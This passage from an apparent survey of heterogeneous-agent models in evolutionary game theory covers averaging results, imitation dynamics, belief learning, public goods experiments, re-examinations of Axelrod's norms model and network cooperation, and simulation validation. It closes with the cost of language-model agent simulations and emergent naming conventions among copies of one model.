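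Weak selection is the limit in which β is close to zero. Zhou and colleagues proved that under weak selection, the share of a mixed population playing A is the average of the shares in single-type populations, weighted by each type's proportion in the mixture. This holds for any game with two actions, whatever the group size.

The proof starts from the shares at which a type stops changing. If xᵢ is the share of type i playing A, the type gains A players at the rate (1 − xᵢ)gᵢ(β(e − π_B)) and loses them at the rate xᵢgᵢ(β(e − π_A)). For small β, the two are equal at

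xᵢ ≈ ½ + ¼sᵢβ(π_A − π_B)

where sᵢ = gᵢ′(0)/gᵢ(0) is the type's sensitivity to payoffs relative to how often it switches anyway. The payoffs depend on everyone's choices, so one type could in principle affect another. But with small β every type plays A about half the time, and π_A and π_B are nearly what they would be if everyone tossed a coin. If one type moves away from an even split by an amount proportional to β, the payoffs change by a similar amount, and the other types multiply that change by β again before responding to it. To a first approximation, then, each type does what it would have done alone.

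Weak selection is a severe restriction because the populations the theorem describes behave almost as if every player tossed a coin. Zhou and colleagues checked the formula with 500 simulated players in groups of three, at β = 0.01. For one of their games and an equal mix of the two functions above, the formula gives 50.02% playing A.

The choice of what to average also matters. The two functions have sensitivities of 0.50 and 0.91, and the mixed population behaves like a uniform one with the mean sensitivity, 0.70. Averaging the two switching probabilities into one function would instead give a sensitivity of 0.56 and underestimate the departure from an even split by a fifth. This method gives frequent switchers extra weight, although each player counts equally in the long run.

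### Stronger responses to payoffs

Zhou and colleagues then raised β as high as 9 in a public goods game with five players. Each player can contribute to a pool, which the game multiplies by a factor between 1.5 and 4.5 and divides equally among all five. They simulated 576 players, some using 1/(1 + e^(−u)) and the rest a similar S-shaped curve about twice as steep at zero. The weighted average of the uniform populations was never off by more than two percentage points, and by less than 0.2 points for β below 1. The weighted average was about as accurate when players interacted only with their neighbours on a lattice.

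The public goods game suits this kind of averaging because a contributor always earns less than a non-contributor by the same amount, however many others contribute. Other players' choices can raise or lower everyone's payoffs and so change how often people switch actions. In a coordination game, they also change which action earns more and by how much.

The earlier coordination game shows the difference. A gives a payoff of x and B gives 1 − x, where x is the share playing A. Each player has an aspiration of one half, and a player with payoff π switches with probability q(2λ(½ − π)), where q is the logit curve. A player on B then switches to A with probability q(λ(2x − 1)), and a player on A stays with the same probability. These aspiration learners behave exactly like the logit players with precision λ, so the earlier results apply to them. The table gives the shares playing A when the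 population starts mostly on A.

| Players | In a uniform population | In an equal mixture |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 1 | 50% | 66% |
| λ = 9 | 99.99% | 99.7% |
| Average | 75% | 83% |

The weighted average is off by eight points. Players with λ = 1 can't coordinate in a population of their own, but in the mixture they lean towards A because the other players' choices make it the better action. The additive rule is therefore accurate when payoffs barely influence choices, or when the payoff gap doesn't depend on what others do.

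### Imitators with payoffs of their own

An aspiration learner needs to know only its own payoff. But an imitator responds directly to other players' actions and payoffs, so one player's type affects another's choice even if the payoff gap is constant.

Fu and Ramazi (2020), in *Evolutionary Matrix-Game Dynamics Under Imitation in Heterogeneous Populations*, studied players who each have their own payoffs from cooperating and defecting. At each step, one randomly chosen player copies the action of the population's highest earner. In their example with 100 players of four types, 35 of whom cooperate at the start, the population either settles down or keeps fluctuating between 37 and 63 cooperators, depending only on the order in which players revise their actions.

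As in the flu-shot example, imitators' choices depend on which types are using each action. If every type always had members using both actions, the number of cooperators would determine who earns most, and that number would end up hovering around a single value. Swings as wide as 26 players can occur because a type can stop using an action entirely and later take it up again. Fu and Ramazi proved that lasting fluctuations need some players who do best by going against the majority. Populations in which everyone plays a coordination game, or everyone plays a prisoner's dilemma, always settle.

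These fluctuations shrink in large populations. In *From Discrete to Continuous Highest-earning Imitation Dynamics*, Aghaeeyan and Ramazi (2026) simulated six types of imitator in populations of 40 to 320, starting with 35% playing A. The gap between the highest and lowest shares playing A towards the end of each run narrowed as the population grew. Aghaeeyan and Ramazi also proved that the fluctuations, measured as a share of the population, shrink to zero as the population size goes to infinity, as they do in the flu-shot model.

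A large population rarely runs out of players of any type on either action. While everyone who revises is moving to B, each type's A players dwindle by the same proportion per unit of time but don't reach zero. The best payoff from each action then depends only on x, and the share playing A follows

dx/dt = 1 − x if the best A payoff is higher, and −x if the best B payoff is higher.

In the six-type example, the two best payoffs are equal at shares of 1.8%, 50.9% and 65.6%. A share that starts at 35% rises to 50.9% and stays there.

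This single equation replaces the simulation in large populations, but it isn't an average-agent model. If every player had the mean payoffs of the six types, A would have a higher payoff than B whenever more than 27% of players chose A, so a population that started with 35% choosing A would all move to A. Imitators copy the players with the highest payoffs, who are not typical. When the share choosing A is near 50.9%, the highest A payoff belongs to a type that makes up 20% of the population and the highest B payoff to one that makes up 12.5%, and the payoffs of the other two thirds have no effect.

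### Beliefs that grow alike

Players can also start out different and become alike as they learn. In a population network game, each node of a network is a large population, and members of neighbouring populations meet to play two-player games. *Heterogeneous Beliefs and Multi-Population Learning in Network Games* (Hu, Soh and Piliouras, 2023) studies agents in such games who begin with different beliefs about how their neighbours will play. The agents learn by smooth fictitious play. They treat their initial belief as if it came from w past observations, add each new observation to the total, and choose by the logit formula given their current belief.

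All agents observe the same thing, the average behaviour of the neighbouring population. In round t each agent moves its belief the same fraction of the way towards that observation, so the gap between any two agents shrinks by the same proportion. Hu and colleagues proved that, in continuous time, the variance of beliefs is

((w + 1)/(w + t + 1))² × initial variance

in every population network game, whatever the payoffs. With w = 9, the gaps halve in 10 rounds and fall to a tenth of their original size in 90.

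The variance in beliefs matters until they converge. Hu and colleagues' equation for the mean belief therefore includes a correction for the Jensen gap, which shrinks to zero as the variance does. The equation leaves out skewness and all higher moments.

*Regret Minimization in Population Network Games* gives a matching result for agents who track regrets, meaning how much better each action would have done on average than what they actually played. The variance of regrets falls in proportion to 1/t². The part of an agent's regret that depends on its own strategy is the same for every action, so it doesn't affect a logit choice. The rest is feedback that all agents share. Differences generally persist under Q-learning and Cross learning, because those agents learn mainly about the actions they take, so two agents who choose differently get different feedback.

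In competitive games, where one side's gains are the other's losses, both learning rules lead to a single logit equilibrium, whatever the initial beliefs or regrets. Hu and colleagues simulated five populations in a line playing matching pennies, a game with infinitely many Nash equilibria in this setup. The middle population always ended up choosing heads and tails equally often. An average-agent model that gives everyone the mean initial belief predicts the final behavior correctly but is slightly wrong about how the populations reach it.

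Coordination games may have several equilibria, and the initial variance can determine which one a population reaches, even though that variance later disappears. Hu and colleagues simulated a stag hunt between two populations, in which S yields 4 against S and 0 against H, while H yields 2 against S and 1 against H. S is therefore the better choice for an agent who believes that more than a third of the others will play it. The mean belief started at 30% in every run. The populations settled on H when the initial variance was small and on S when it was large.

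Suppose the agents choose almost without error. If they all believe that 30% will play S, nearly all choose H, and their beliefs fall towards zero. If instead half believe 0% and half believe 60%, half of them play S, so everyone observes 50% and adjusts towards it. The pessimists' belief passes one third after about 2w rounds, while the optimists' belief is still above 50%, and from then on everyone plays S.

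Hu and colleagues present variance in beliefs as helping agents reach the better equilibrium, but whether it helps depends on the payoffs. Wide disagreement pushes play towards an even split, where S is the better action in their game. If S were better only when at least two thirds of the others played it, agents who all expected 70% to play S would coordinate on it. If half expected 40% and half expected 100%, the mean would still be 70%, but only half would play S at first. Beliefs would then fall towards 50%, and everyone would end up playing H.

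In simulations of regret learners playing battle of the sexes, a coordination game in which the two sides prefer different outcomes, the initial distribution of regrets also affected which equilibrium the agents reached. The variance had almost vanished by step 14, but by then the populations were already moving toward one equilibrium.

Both proofs assume that agents differ only in where they start. If they also differed in precision, their beliefs would still converge, but their choices would not.

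### Why contributions to a public good decline

In laboratory public goods games, people contribute a fair amount at first and then less and less in later rounds. One explanation is that some people are selfish and the rest stop contributing when they notice. Fischbacher and Gächter (2010), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding in Public Goods*, measured how their subjects differed and then tested whether those differences were needed to explain the decline.

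Their 140 subjects were students in Zurich who played in groups of four. Each had 20 tokens to keep or contribute, and every contributed token paid 0.4 to each member of the group. A contributor therefore lost 0.6 on each token, while the group received 1.6 in total.

In one part of the experiment, subjects filled in a schedule of how much they would contribute for each possible average contribution, from 0 to 20, by the other three group members. One randomly chosen member of each group had to follow their schedule, so subjects had a reason to answer truthfully. In the other part, subjects played ten rounds in new random groups each round and also guessed what the others would contribute. Half the sessions ran the two parts in the opposite order, which did not significantly change the schedules.

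| Type | Share of subjects |
|---|---|
| Conditional cooperators, who give more when others give more | 55% |
| Free riders, who never give anything | 23% |
| Triangle contributors, who give more up to a point and then less | 12% |
| Unclassifiable | 10% |

Contributions fell over the ten rounds in all six sessions. Fischbacher and Gächter estimated that a subject's belief about the others' contributions was 0.415 times what the others had contributed in the previous round, plus 0.569 times the subject's own previous belief, plus 0.118. The two weights sum to nearly 1, so beliefs fall only if contributions fall.

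They then replaced the subjects with simulated players, keeping the actual groups and first-round choices. When every player contributed exactly what they believed others would, contributions stayed at the initial eight tokens. When players used the subjects' own schedules and the estimated belief rule, contributions fell much as they had in the laboratory. Some of this agreement is to be expected, because Fischbacher and Gächter estimated the belief rule, and the weight players gave to their schedules, from the same ten rounds.

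To remove the differences between players, Fischbacher and Gächter gave everyone the average schedule, which was to contribute 0.956 plus 0.425 times what the others contribute. The result was almost the same, except that the simulated contributions stopped falling towards the end, while the subjects' kept declining. They concluded that cooperation declines because the average person only partly matches others, and that free riders merely speed up the decline.

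The average schedule includes the free riders' zeros, so this simulation doesn't quite remove them. Excluding those zeros raises the schedule to about 1.24 plus 0.55 times the others' contribution. If players expect others to repeat their last contribution, contributions that start at eight tokens fall to 4.4 in the next round with the zeros included and to 5.7 without them. They eventually settle at 1.7 and 2.8 tokens, respectively. Cooperation therefore declines even without free riders, though more slowly and not quite as far.

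The average works here because the schedules are roughly straight lines and the groups keep changing. If player i contributes aᵢ + kᵢbᵢ, where bᵢ is their belief about the others, the mean contribution is

ā + k̄b̄ + cov(kᵢ, bᵢ)

The first two terms are the average schedule applied to the average belief. The covariance is large only if people who match others' contributions more closely also tend to expect higher, or lower, contributions than other people do. Regrouping everyone in each round exposes them all to similar contributions, which keeps beliefs from becoming correlated with types.

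Fixed groups would be different, because each player would keep meeting the same people. If 23% of people are free riders, 35% of random groups of four have none, 42% have one and 23% have two or more. If everyone else follows the average schedule calculated without the free riders' zeros, contributions per person settle at 2.8 tokens in a group with no free riders, 1.5 with one and 0.8 with two. The average over all groups is about 1.75, close to the 1.7 from the average schedule that includes the zeros. The schedule that includes them would therefore predict total contributions well but give almost no information about which groups cooperate.

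Even these figures understate the differences between groups, because the other subjects also differed from one another. Thirteen of the 140 had schedules that exactly matched the contributions of the other group members, and a fixed group of four such people could keep contributing at whatever level it started.

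## Two simulation results that failed later tests

Fischbacher and Gächter could compare their simulated players with the people whose answers they were based on. Many simulations of cooperation instead use rules the modeller made up, with no data to check them against. Later work undermined two influential results from such simulations. The first, about norms, came from runs that were too few and too short. The second, about networks, relied on agents copying their neighbours in a way that people don't seem to.

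### Punishing people who fail to punish

Axelrod (1986), in *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms*, used a simulation to study how groups stop their members from cheating when no authority does it for them. Each of 20 players has two traits, boldness and vengefulness, each set to one of eight evenly spaced values from 0 to 1.

In each generation, every player gets four chances to defect, for example by cheating on an exam. For each chance, the program draws a probability S, anywhere from 0 to 1, that any other player will see the defection. The player knows S and defects if S is lower than their boldness. Anyone who sees a defection punishes it with a probability equal to their vengefulness.

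| Event | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Defecting | 3 to the defector |
| Someone else defecting | −1 to every other player |
| Receiving a punishment | −9 each time |
| Punishing someone | −2 each time |

In one of Axelrod's runs, a player called Lee had a boldness of 2/7 and a vengefulness of 4/7. Lee gained 3 points by defecting once, but lost 9 because one player saw the defection and punished it. Lee also lost 36 points from the other players' 36 defections and 18 from punishing nine of them, for a total of −60.

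After the four chances, players who scored at least one standard deviation above the average leave two offspring with the same traits, those at least one standard deviation below leave none, and the rest leave one. The program then adjusts the population back to 20. It stores each player's traits as six bits and flips each bit with 1% probability, which makes about 1.2 mutations per generation across all players.

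Axelrod ran this simulation five times for 100 generations. Two runs ended with high boldness and almost no vengefulness, two with little of either, and one with moderate vengefulness and almost no boldness. To see where the populations were heading, he pooled all 500 generations and calculated the average change from each combination of traits. Boldness fell first, because punishment lowered defectors' scores. Vengefulness then fell, because punishing lowered the punishers' own scores and brought them no benefit. Once nobody punished, boldness rose again. Axelrod concluded that the norm against defection collapses.

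In a second version, a player who sees a defection and doesn't punish it can also be seen and punished. The punished player again loses 9 points and the punisher loses 2. Axelrod called such a norm a metanorm. One of his examples was denunciation in communist countries, where failing to join in was itself an offence. The model assumes that players punish non-punishers exactly as readily as they punish defectors. In all five runs, vengefulness rose quickly, boldness fell, and the norm was in place after 100 generations. Axelrod concluded that metanorms can prevent defection if the population is vengeful enough at the start.

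### The same game for a million generations

Galan and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, wrote a new program from Axelrod's published description. They ran each version 1,000 times for up to a million generations, about two million times as much simulation as Axelrod had done. They stress that nobody had the computing power for this in 1986.

In the game without metanorms, the norm collapsed almost every time, as Axelrod had concluded. After only 100 generations, the runs were at different stages, so it isn't surprising that his five runs ended in three different ways.

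With metanorms, the new program also reproduced Axelrod's result at 100 generations, when nearly all runs had an established norm. But the norm usually collapsed as the runs continued. Adding more 100-generation runs to Axelrod's five would not have revealed this collapse.

Starting conditions can't matter in the long run either. The model is a Markov chain, so the present traits of all the players determine the probabilities of what happens next. Mutation can turn any population into any other in a single step, however rarely, so the share of time the model spends in each state over a very long run is the same wherever it starts. There are too many possible states (64²⁰, or about 10³⁶) to calculate these shares directly, but long simulations can estimate them. *Axelrod's metanorms models*, a short technical note, adds that without mutation, a population in which everyone has the same traits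 would never change, so the starting point would still matter.

The payoffs show how the norm fails. Suppose everyone is fully vengeful and one player becomes slightly bolder than b. The extra defections are ones that each other player sees with a probability of about b. The defector gains 3 from each and expects punishment from 19 players with probability b, which costs 171b. Every other player loses 1 from the defection and 2b from punishing it. Reproduction depends on doing better than others, so the difference is what counts:

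(3 − 171b) − (−1 − 2b) = 4 − 169b

Greater boldness therefore benefits an agent only up to a level of 4/169, or about 2.4%. Galan and Izquierdo proved that, if traits can take any value, a single mutant can invade all but two states. One has this level of boldness and full vengefulness, and the other is complete collapse, with maximum boldness and no vengefulness. Without metanorms, collapse is the only state that a single mutant can't invade.

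The simulated players can't have a boldness of 2.4%, because the lowest value above zero is 1/7. Most therefore have none, and hardly anyone defects. When nobody defects, vengefulness doesn't affect payoffs, so it drifts randomly. If a bold mutant appears while vengefulness is still high, others punish the mutant and anyone who ignores the defection, and vengefulness recovers. If average vengefulness has drifted below about a quarter, a player with a boldness of 1/7 does better, and so do players who ignore the defection. Boldness then rises, vengefulness falls further, and the norm collapses.

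The time this takes depends on details that Axelrod chose arbitrarily. Galan and Izquierdo changed several of them, one at a time, in 1,000 runs of up to 200,000 generations.

| Change to the metanorms game | Result |
|---|---|
| Mutation rate of 0.1% instead of 1% | The norm collapses much sooner, and the collapse is more lasting |
| Punishment of non-punishers costs a tenth as much to both sides | The norm collapses quickly and doesn't recover |
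| Defecting earns 10 instead of 3 | The norm lasts in almost all runs |
| Two random players compete for each place in the next generation | The norm collapses quickly, and in the long run almost always |

Rarer mutations give vengefulness more time to drift before an agent defects. Selecting players through competition between random pairs is noisier than Axelrod's method, so vengefulness drifts further in each generation. Two other selection methods, also noisier than Axelrod's, gave different results from his, although all four methods reward success.

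Raising the reward for defecting has the strangest effect. When everyone is fully vengeful, a player with a boldness of 1/7 scores only about 0.15 points less than the others per chance to defect if the reward is 10, compared with 1.15 points less if it is 3. Some players therefore keep defecting at the higher reward, and players who don't punish them get caught often enough to keep vengefulness high.

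The formulas behind these explanations mostly give all players the same traits, as an average-agent model does, and Galan and Izquierdo describe a case where this is misleading. In the game without metanorms, the formulas show that a player always benefits from becoming less vengeful, unless nobody is bold. Suppose that two of the 20 players are fully bold and nobody is vengeful. If each player has one chance to defect, the two bold players score 2 each and the others score −2. If one bold player becomes fully vengeful, its average score falls to 1, but its rival's falls to −2.5, so the vengeful player alone has the highest score. Galan and Izquierdo therefore used simulation to test what the formulas suggested.

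Galan and Izquierdo defend the use of long runs, even though no society keeps the same rules for a million generations. They point out that the model doesn't specify how long a generation is, so nobody knows whether 100 generations is a short time. They also argue that a short run can show only whether metanorms delay a collapse, while Axelrod asked whether they prevent it. The objection to long runs doesn't apply to the changed payoffs, which lead to a quick collapse. Those payoffs weaken the punishment of non-punishers, which is arguably more realistic, since people who would shout at a queue-jumper rarely shout as loudly at someone who said nothing.

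### Cooperation around hubs

In 1992, Martin Nowak and Robert May simulated a prisoner's dilemma on a square lattice, in which each player copied its most successful neighbour. Cooperators survived by forming clusters. In 2005, Francisco Santos and Jorge Pacheco simulated the game on scale-free networks, which have a few well-connected hubs. *Does the scale-free topology favor the emergence of cooperation?*, a paper re-examining their result, reports that cooperation became dominant over the whole range of payoffs Santos and Pacheco tried, in both the prisoner's dilemma and the snowdrift game.

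Their agents add up their payoffs from all their neighbours and tend to copy a neighbour with a higher total. Suppose an agent gets 1 from mutual cooperation, 10/7 from defecting against a cooperator, and nothing otherwise. A hub with 50 neighbours, half of whom cooperate, gets 25 by cooperating and about 36 by defecting. A neighbour with only two links can't get more than 2.9, so it tends to copy the hub whether the hub cooperates or defects. A cooperating hub therefore ends up surrounded by cooperators, and its payoff rises towards 50. A defecting hub ends up surrounded by defectors and gets nothing, so it is likely to copy someone else.

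This depends on adding up each player's payoffs from all its neighbours. Per neighbour, the cooperating hub earns only 0.5, while a defector with two cooperating neighbours earns 1.43. *Participation costs dismiss the advantage of heterogeneous networks in evolution of cooperation* reaches a related result by subtracting a cost from players' payoffs for every game. Hubs play the most games and so lose the most, and heterogeneous networks favour cooperation only when the participation cost is low.

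The re-examination of Santos and Pacheco's result also found that it depends strongly on how players update their strategies. The review *Evolutionary game theory* (2009) compared networks in which players' numbers of neighbours varied not at all, moderately or enormously. More variation clearly helped cooperation in snowdrift games. In the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, the effect was limited and depended on the update rule. In stag hunts, more variation reduced cooperation when players always copied their best-performing neighbour.

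### Equations for networks with hubs

A modeller can also replace such a simulation with equations. Heterogeneous mean-field theory groups players by their number of neighbours k and follows the share ρₖ of each group that cooperates. A randomly chosen link is more likely to lead to a player with many links, so the chance of finding a cooperator at the end of it is

Θ = Σ k P(k) ρₖ / k̄

where P(k) is the share of players with k neighbours and k̄ is the average number. This is a distribution model in which a player's type is its number of neighbours.

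In *Evolutionary network games*, Cimini (2017) compared this theory with simulations of two games. In the coordination game, a cooperator earns α for each cooperating neighbour and loses a fixed amount c, while a defector earns nothing. If c is 0.5, α is 0.02 and half of all links lead to cooperators, a cooperator with 6 neighbours loses 0.44 overall, while one with 100 neighbours gains 0.5. The largest hubs have more neighbours in larger networks, so the theory predicts that some cooperation survives in an infinitely large scale-free network however small α is. As predicted, the value of α at which cooperation appeared in the simulations shrank towards zero as the networks grew. An average-agent model, in which everyone has k̄ neighbours, instead predicts a fixed threshold.

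In the best-shot game, a player earns 1 if it or any neighbour cooperates, minus c if it cooperates itself. When players imitate one another, *Dynamics to equilibrium in Network Games* (2014) found excellent agreement between the average-agent model and simulations of 10,000 players, on both random and scale-free networks. A defector next to a cooperator always earns c more than the cooperator, however many neighbours each has, so hubs have no special influence. Everyone ends up defecting, even though any single player would then gain by cooperating.

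The theory may fit the prisoner's dilemma less well than these two games, because it treats all players with the same number of neighbours alike, as if the links kept changing. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation grows around a hub because the hub keeps the same neighbours, who copy it.

Average-based formulas can work on very uneven networks when the question is narrower. *Evolution of Cooperation on Stochastic Block Models* (2018) derived a formula for the benefit at which natural selection begins to favour cooperation, and tested it on 10,000 generated networks from each of several families, including seven in which a few players have very many neighbours. The results clustered closely around the predicted values.

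When an equation and a simulation use the same imitation rule, their agreement is evidence that the calculation is right, but not that people follow the rule.

### What people did on the same kinds of network

Experiments with people on lattices had already found little of the expected cooperation. Grujić, Fosco and colleagues (2010), in *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*, had people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma on a lattice. A few players mostly cooperated, a larger group mostly defected, and most were what the experimenters called moody conditional cooperators, who were more likely to cooperate after their neighbours had cooperated, but only if they had just cooperated themselves.

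In *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*, Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012) analysed the decisions of 400 players in 25 independent groups. Players in 15 groups had fixed neighbours on a lattice, while those in the other ten had neighbours who changed after every round.

In *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity*, Gracia-Lázaro, Cuesta and colleagues (2012) simulated 10,000 players using the observed behaviour. A moody player cooperates with probability d + γc if it cooperated in the last round and a + βc if it defected, where c is the share of its neighbours who cooperated in that round. The level of cooperation was the same in a well-mixed population, on a square lattice, on a random network and on a scale-free network.

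A short calculation gives the same level. If P is the moody players' long-run probability of cooperating, then

P = (d + γc)P + (a + βc)(1 − P)

and c is the average over the three types. In one of the paper's examples, 5.3% of players cooperate two thirds of the time, 58.6% cooperate one third of the time, and the rest are moody, with d = 0.345, γ = 0.64, a = 0.224 and β = −0.072. Cooperation starts at 59% and settles at 34.4%.

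An average-agent model is almost as good here. If everyone uses the average of the three types' rules, cooperation settles at 34.9%. The responses are linear, so there is hardly any Jensen gap. They also don't depend on payoffs or on the number of neighbours, so hubs have no extra influence. The network does affect earnings, because a player's income depends on its neighbours' types. The model takes the players' responses as given, so it can't predict what would happen if the payoffs changed.

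*Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues, 2012) then tested the prediction on 1,229 students aged 17 and 18 from 42 schools in the Spanish region of Aragón. The experiment placed 625 students on a 25-by-25 lattice with four neighbours each, and 604 on a network where the number of neighbours ranged from 2 to 16. In each round, every student chose either to cooperate with all their neighbours or to defect against all of them. Students earned 7 units for mutual cooperation, 10 for defecting against a cooperator, and nothing otherwise. Earlier simulations predicted a high level of cooperation at these payoffs, especially on the uneven network.

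On both networks, cooperation started at around 60%, soon fell to about 40% and then slowly declined to about 30%. The two curves were almost identical, and the spread of individual cooperation rates did not differ significantly between the networks. When the experimenters reshuffled everyone's neighbours after each round, cooperation was low from the start.

The students' individual decisions suggest that the simulations failed because of their imitation rule. Whether a student cooperated depended on their own last action and on how many neighbours had cooperated, but not on the difference between what cooperating and defecting had earned those neighbours, although the screen showed the payoffs. The simulated hubs spread cooperation only because their neighbours copied high earners. Simulations of players who choose the best response to their neighbours' last actions, and so ignore what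 the neighbours earn, had also shown no benefit from networks.

The experiment had limits. Hubs in the simulations owed their influence to total earnings, but the students saw only earnings per neighbour on the screen. The largest hub had only 16 neighbours, and there were too few hubs to show whether they behaved differently. Each network also held only one population, in which everyone's choices affected everyone else's. The prediction did not include the slow decline to 30%, because the simulated players never changed type. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues suspect that some moody cooperators gave up and became defectors.

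Hubs may matter more when certain types of player occupy them. *Coordination of network heterogeneity and individual preferences promotes collective fairness* describes experiments with ultimatum games, in which one player proposes a division and the other can reject it. The experimenters identified players who strongly preferred fair divisions and gave them positions with many neighbours. The proposers around them made fairer offers. Knowing the network and the mix of types separately would not have been enough to predict this.

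### Checks on a simulation

Galan and Izquierdo distinguish three ways a simulation can produce a result unrelated to the theory behind it. The modeller may have made an arbitrary assumption that turns out to matter, the program may not match its description, or the computer may run the program in an unexpected way, for example by rounding numbers.

Rewriting a program from its published description tests the description as well as the code. Rerunning Axelrod's own program would not have revealed that his article didn't specify how to bring the population back to 20 players, or what to do when all players have the same score. Galan and Izquierdo report that how a program handles equal scores can significantly change the long-run results. Equal scores are common when the norm is in place, because nobody is defecting.

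A modeller who does only a few runs may miss a common outcome. An outcome that occurs in 30% of runs has a 17% chance of not appearing in any of five runs. Runs must also be long enough, and no fixed number of steps is enough for every model. It helps to start runs from very different populations and continue until the starting point no longer affects the results.

Varying a simulation's parameters shows for which values a conclusion holds. Galan and Izquierdo recommend also varying the parts of the program that the theory leaves open. In Axelrod's theory, successful strategies spread, but four reasonable ways to program this gave different results. A conclusion can be attributed to the theory only if it holds in all the versions that fit the theory equally well.

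The order in which agents act is one of those open choices. In Arthur's bar model, attendance alternates between 100 and zero if everyone decides at once based on last week's figure. If one randomly chosen person reconsiders at a time, attendance moves to 60 and stays within one of it. If a tenth of the people reconsider each week, it fluctuates between about 54 and 64. The equations in *Mean Dynamics* require that only a small share of agents revise at each step. A modeller can check whether the share is small enough by halving it and seeing whether the result changes.

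It also helps to simplify a model until it can be solved mathematically. A simulation of a large population of identical agents should follow the mean dynamic, and if it doesn't, there is probably an error in the code or the derivation. For the norms game, the two-trait formulas also suggested the payoff changes that Galan and Izquierdo then simulated.

None of these checks would have exposed the problem with hubs, because the simulations did what the modellers intended. The experimenters exposed it with data on individual decisions, by comparing what each student did next with what that student had just seen. Aggregate data would not have been enough to identify the students' rule, because many rules produce 30% cooperation.

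### Models that are solvable and models that are realistic

Simplifying a model makes it easier to solve but less like the population it describes. Richard Levins made a broader version of this argument about population biology in 1966. He thought no model could be general, realistic and precise at once, so modellers must give up some of one quality to get more of the others. He recommended building several models with different simplifications and trusting the results they share.

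Robert Axtell's 2000 paper *Why Agents?* classifies the uses of simulation by how fully a model's equations can be solved. If they have a complete solution, a simulation can check and illustrate it. If they have only a partial solution, a simulation can fill in the rest, such as whether the population reaches an equilibrium that the equations identify. If nobody can solve the equations, or even write them down usefully, simulation may be the only method available. In a more recent review of agent-based modelling in economics and finance, Axtell and Doyne Farmer present it as a way to relax the standard assumptions of economic models.

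A model's place in this scheme can change as people work on it. Granovetter simulated crowds with friendships because attempts to solve that model had failed, but his model without friendships now has exact solutions for crowds of any size. Axelrod used simulation because he thought deductive mathematics was often impossible for evolutionary models. His norms game turned out to be partly solvable, and solving that part explained why the simulation had misled him.

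Adami, Schossau and Hintze (2014; journal version 2016), in *Evolutionary Game Theory using Agent-based Methods*, argue that simulation can handle cases that mathematics can't. They don't think a finite population alone justifies abandoning equations, because mathematicians can often calculate the chance that a new strategy takes over such a population. That calculation assumes that mutations are rare enough for each new strategy to spread or die out before the next one arrives.

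Adami and colleagues use a rule of thumb for when this is so. With N agents, a rate μ of beneficial mutations and an average advantage s from each, 2Nμ must be far below 1/ln(Ns/2). In a typical simulation of 1,000 agents, perhaps one in ten gets a beneficial mutation with an advantage of 10%, which makes the left side 200 and the right side about 0.25. Real bacteria are also far outside the range, at about 200 and 0.1. Many new strategies compete at the same time, and each success changes which mutations can appear next. Adami and colleagues think this continual novelty is the most interesting part of evolution, and they argue that equations for a fixed list of strategies omit it. They also think mathematics is crucial for validating simulations.

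In their published comment on the article, *Only the combination of mathematics and agent-based simulations*, Hilbe and Traulsen accept the last point but think the article underrates mathematics. The replicator equation dates from the 1970s, and theorists have since developed methods for finite populations, strong selection, arbitrary mutation rates and continuous ranges of strategies. Hilbe and Traulsen see simulations as easier to write, more flexible and better able to cope with complexity, but equations as making the assumptions explicit and showing at once how a parameter affects the result. Simulations can seem arbitrary without a solved case to compare them with, and the comparison is possible only if the programmer has allowed for it.

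In Hilbe and Traulsen's main example, William Press was searching by computer for stable strategies in the repeated prisoner's dilemma when his program crashed at certain points. The usual remedy is to let players make occasional mistakes, which removes the crashes. Press instead noticed that the points all lay on a plane, and Freeman Dyson found that a certain determinant is zero there. Some of these zero-determinant strategies fix the opponent's payoff whatever the opponent does, and others guarantee the player at least as much as the opponent. They are such a small fraction of all strategies that a program drawing strategies at random will practically never pick one. Hilbe and Traulsen conclude that anyone who used only simulations would have missed them.

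That is a little too strong, because simulated agents can learn such strategies. Wolfe and Plotkin's mixed-rate learners approached one of them, generous tit-for-tat, against which every opponent earns the same. But the simulation alone would have given only the values of p and q, and we need the payoff formula to see what is special about them.

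## Populations of language-model agents

Galan and Izquierdo could run the norms game for a million generations because each simulated decision took only a few arithmetic operations. In a newer kind of agent-based simulation, a language model makes the decisions. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. The simulation sends the model a written description of an agent's situation, called the prompt, and treats the answer as the agent's action. The modeller doesn't have to write a switching rule, and agents can respond to things that are hard to express as payoffs, such as a rumour or an anxious wait at a bus stop.

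### The price of a decision

A run with N agents and T rounds needs at least N × T calls to the model. In *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents*, Qian (2026) made 43,074 calls to a leading commercial model for $138.76, or about a third of a cent per call. At that price, a thousand runs of Axelrod's game, lasting a million generations each, would cost about $260 million just for the calls in which agents decide whether to defect.

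*GenWorld* (2026), a simulated city, would need about 19 million language-model calls per simulated day if 200,000 residents each made a decision every 15 minutes. At one second per call, making them one after another would take 222 days. Running calls in parallel takes less time but costs the same. With the *Shachi* (2025) framework, a simulated stock market took about eight minutes to run with 50 agents and about nine with 500, although the larger market needed ten times as many calls.

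The number of model calls needed to simulate language-model agents discourages the repeated runs that would expose a misleading simulation. *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation* (2026) puts each of two economic simulations at 500,000 calls, and calibration multiplies that figure by the number of runs. A slightly inaccurate mean-field average may therefore be more useful than a simulation that is too expensive to repeat.

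### Storing the model's answers

Copies of one model have the same choice probabilities when they receive the same prompt. If there are few possible prompts, a modeller can query the model once for each and store the answers.

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) describes an experiment that repeatedly paired agents from a population of 24 copies of one model. Each agent picked a name from a list, gaining 100 points if the two names matched and losing 50 if they didn't. The prompt listed the agent's last five encounters and did not mention a wider population. The population settled on a single name with all four models tested, and populations of 200 did so too.

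Populations settled on some names more often than others, even when single agents had no preference. With one model and a choice between the letters Q and M, agents with no memories picked M 50.8% of the time, which is not significantly different from half. Testing one agent in isolation would therefore have missed the bias that appeared as agents interacted. By their third encounter, they picked M 56.3% of the time. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M picked M 84.8% of the time, while an agent with the mirror-image history picked Q only 45.1% of the time.

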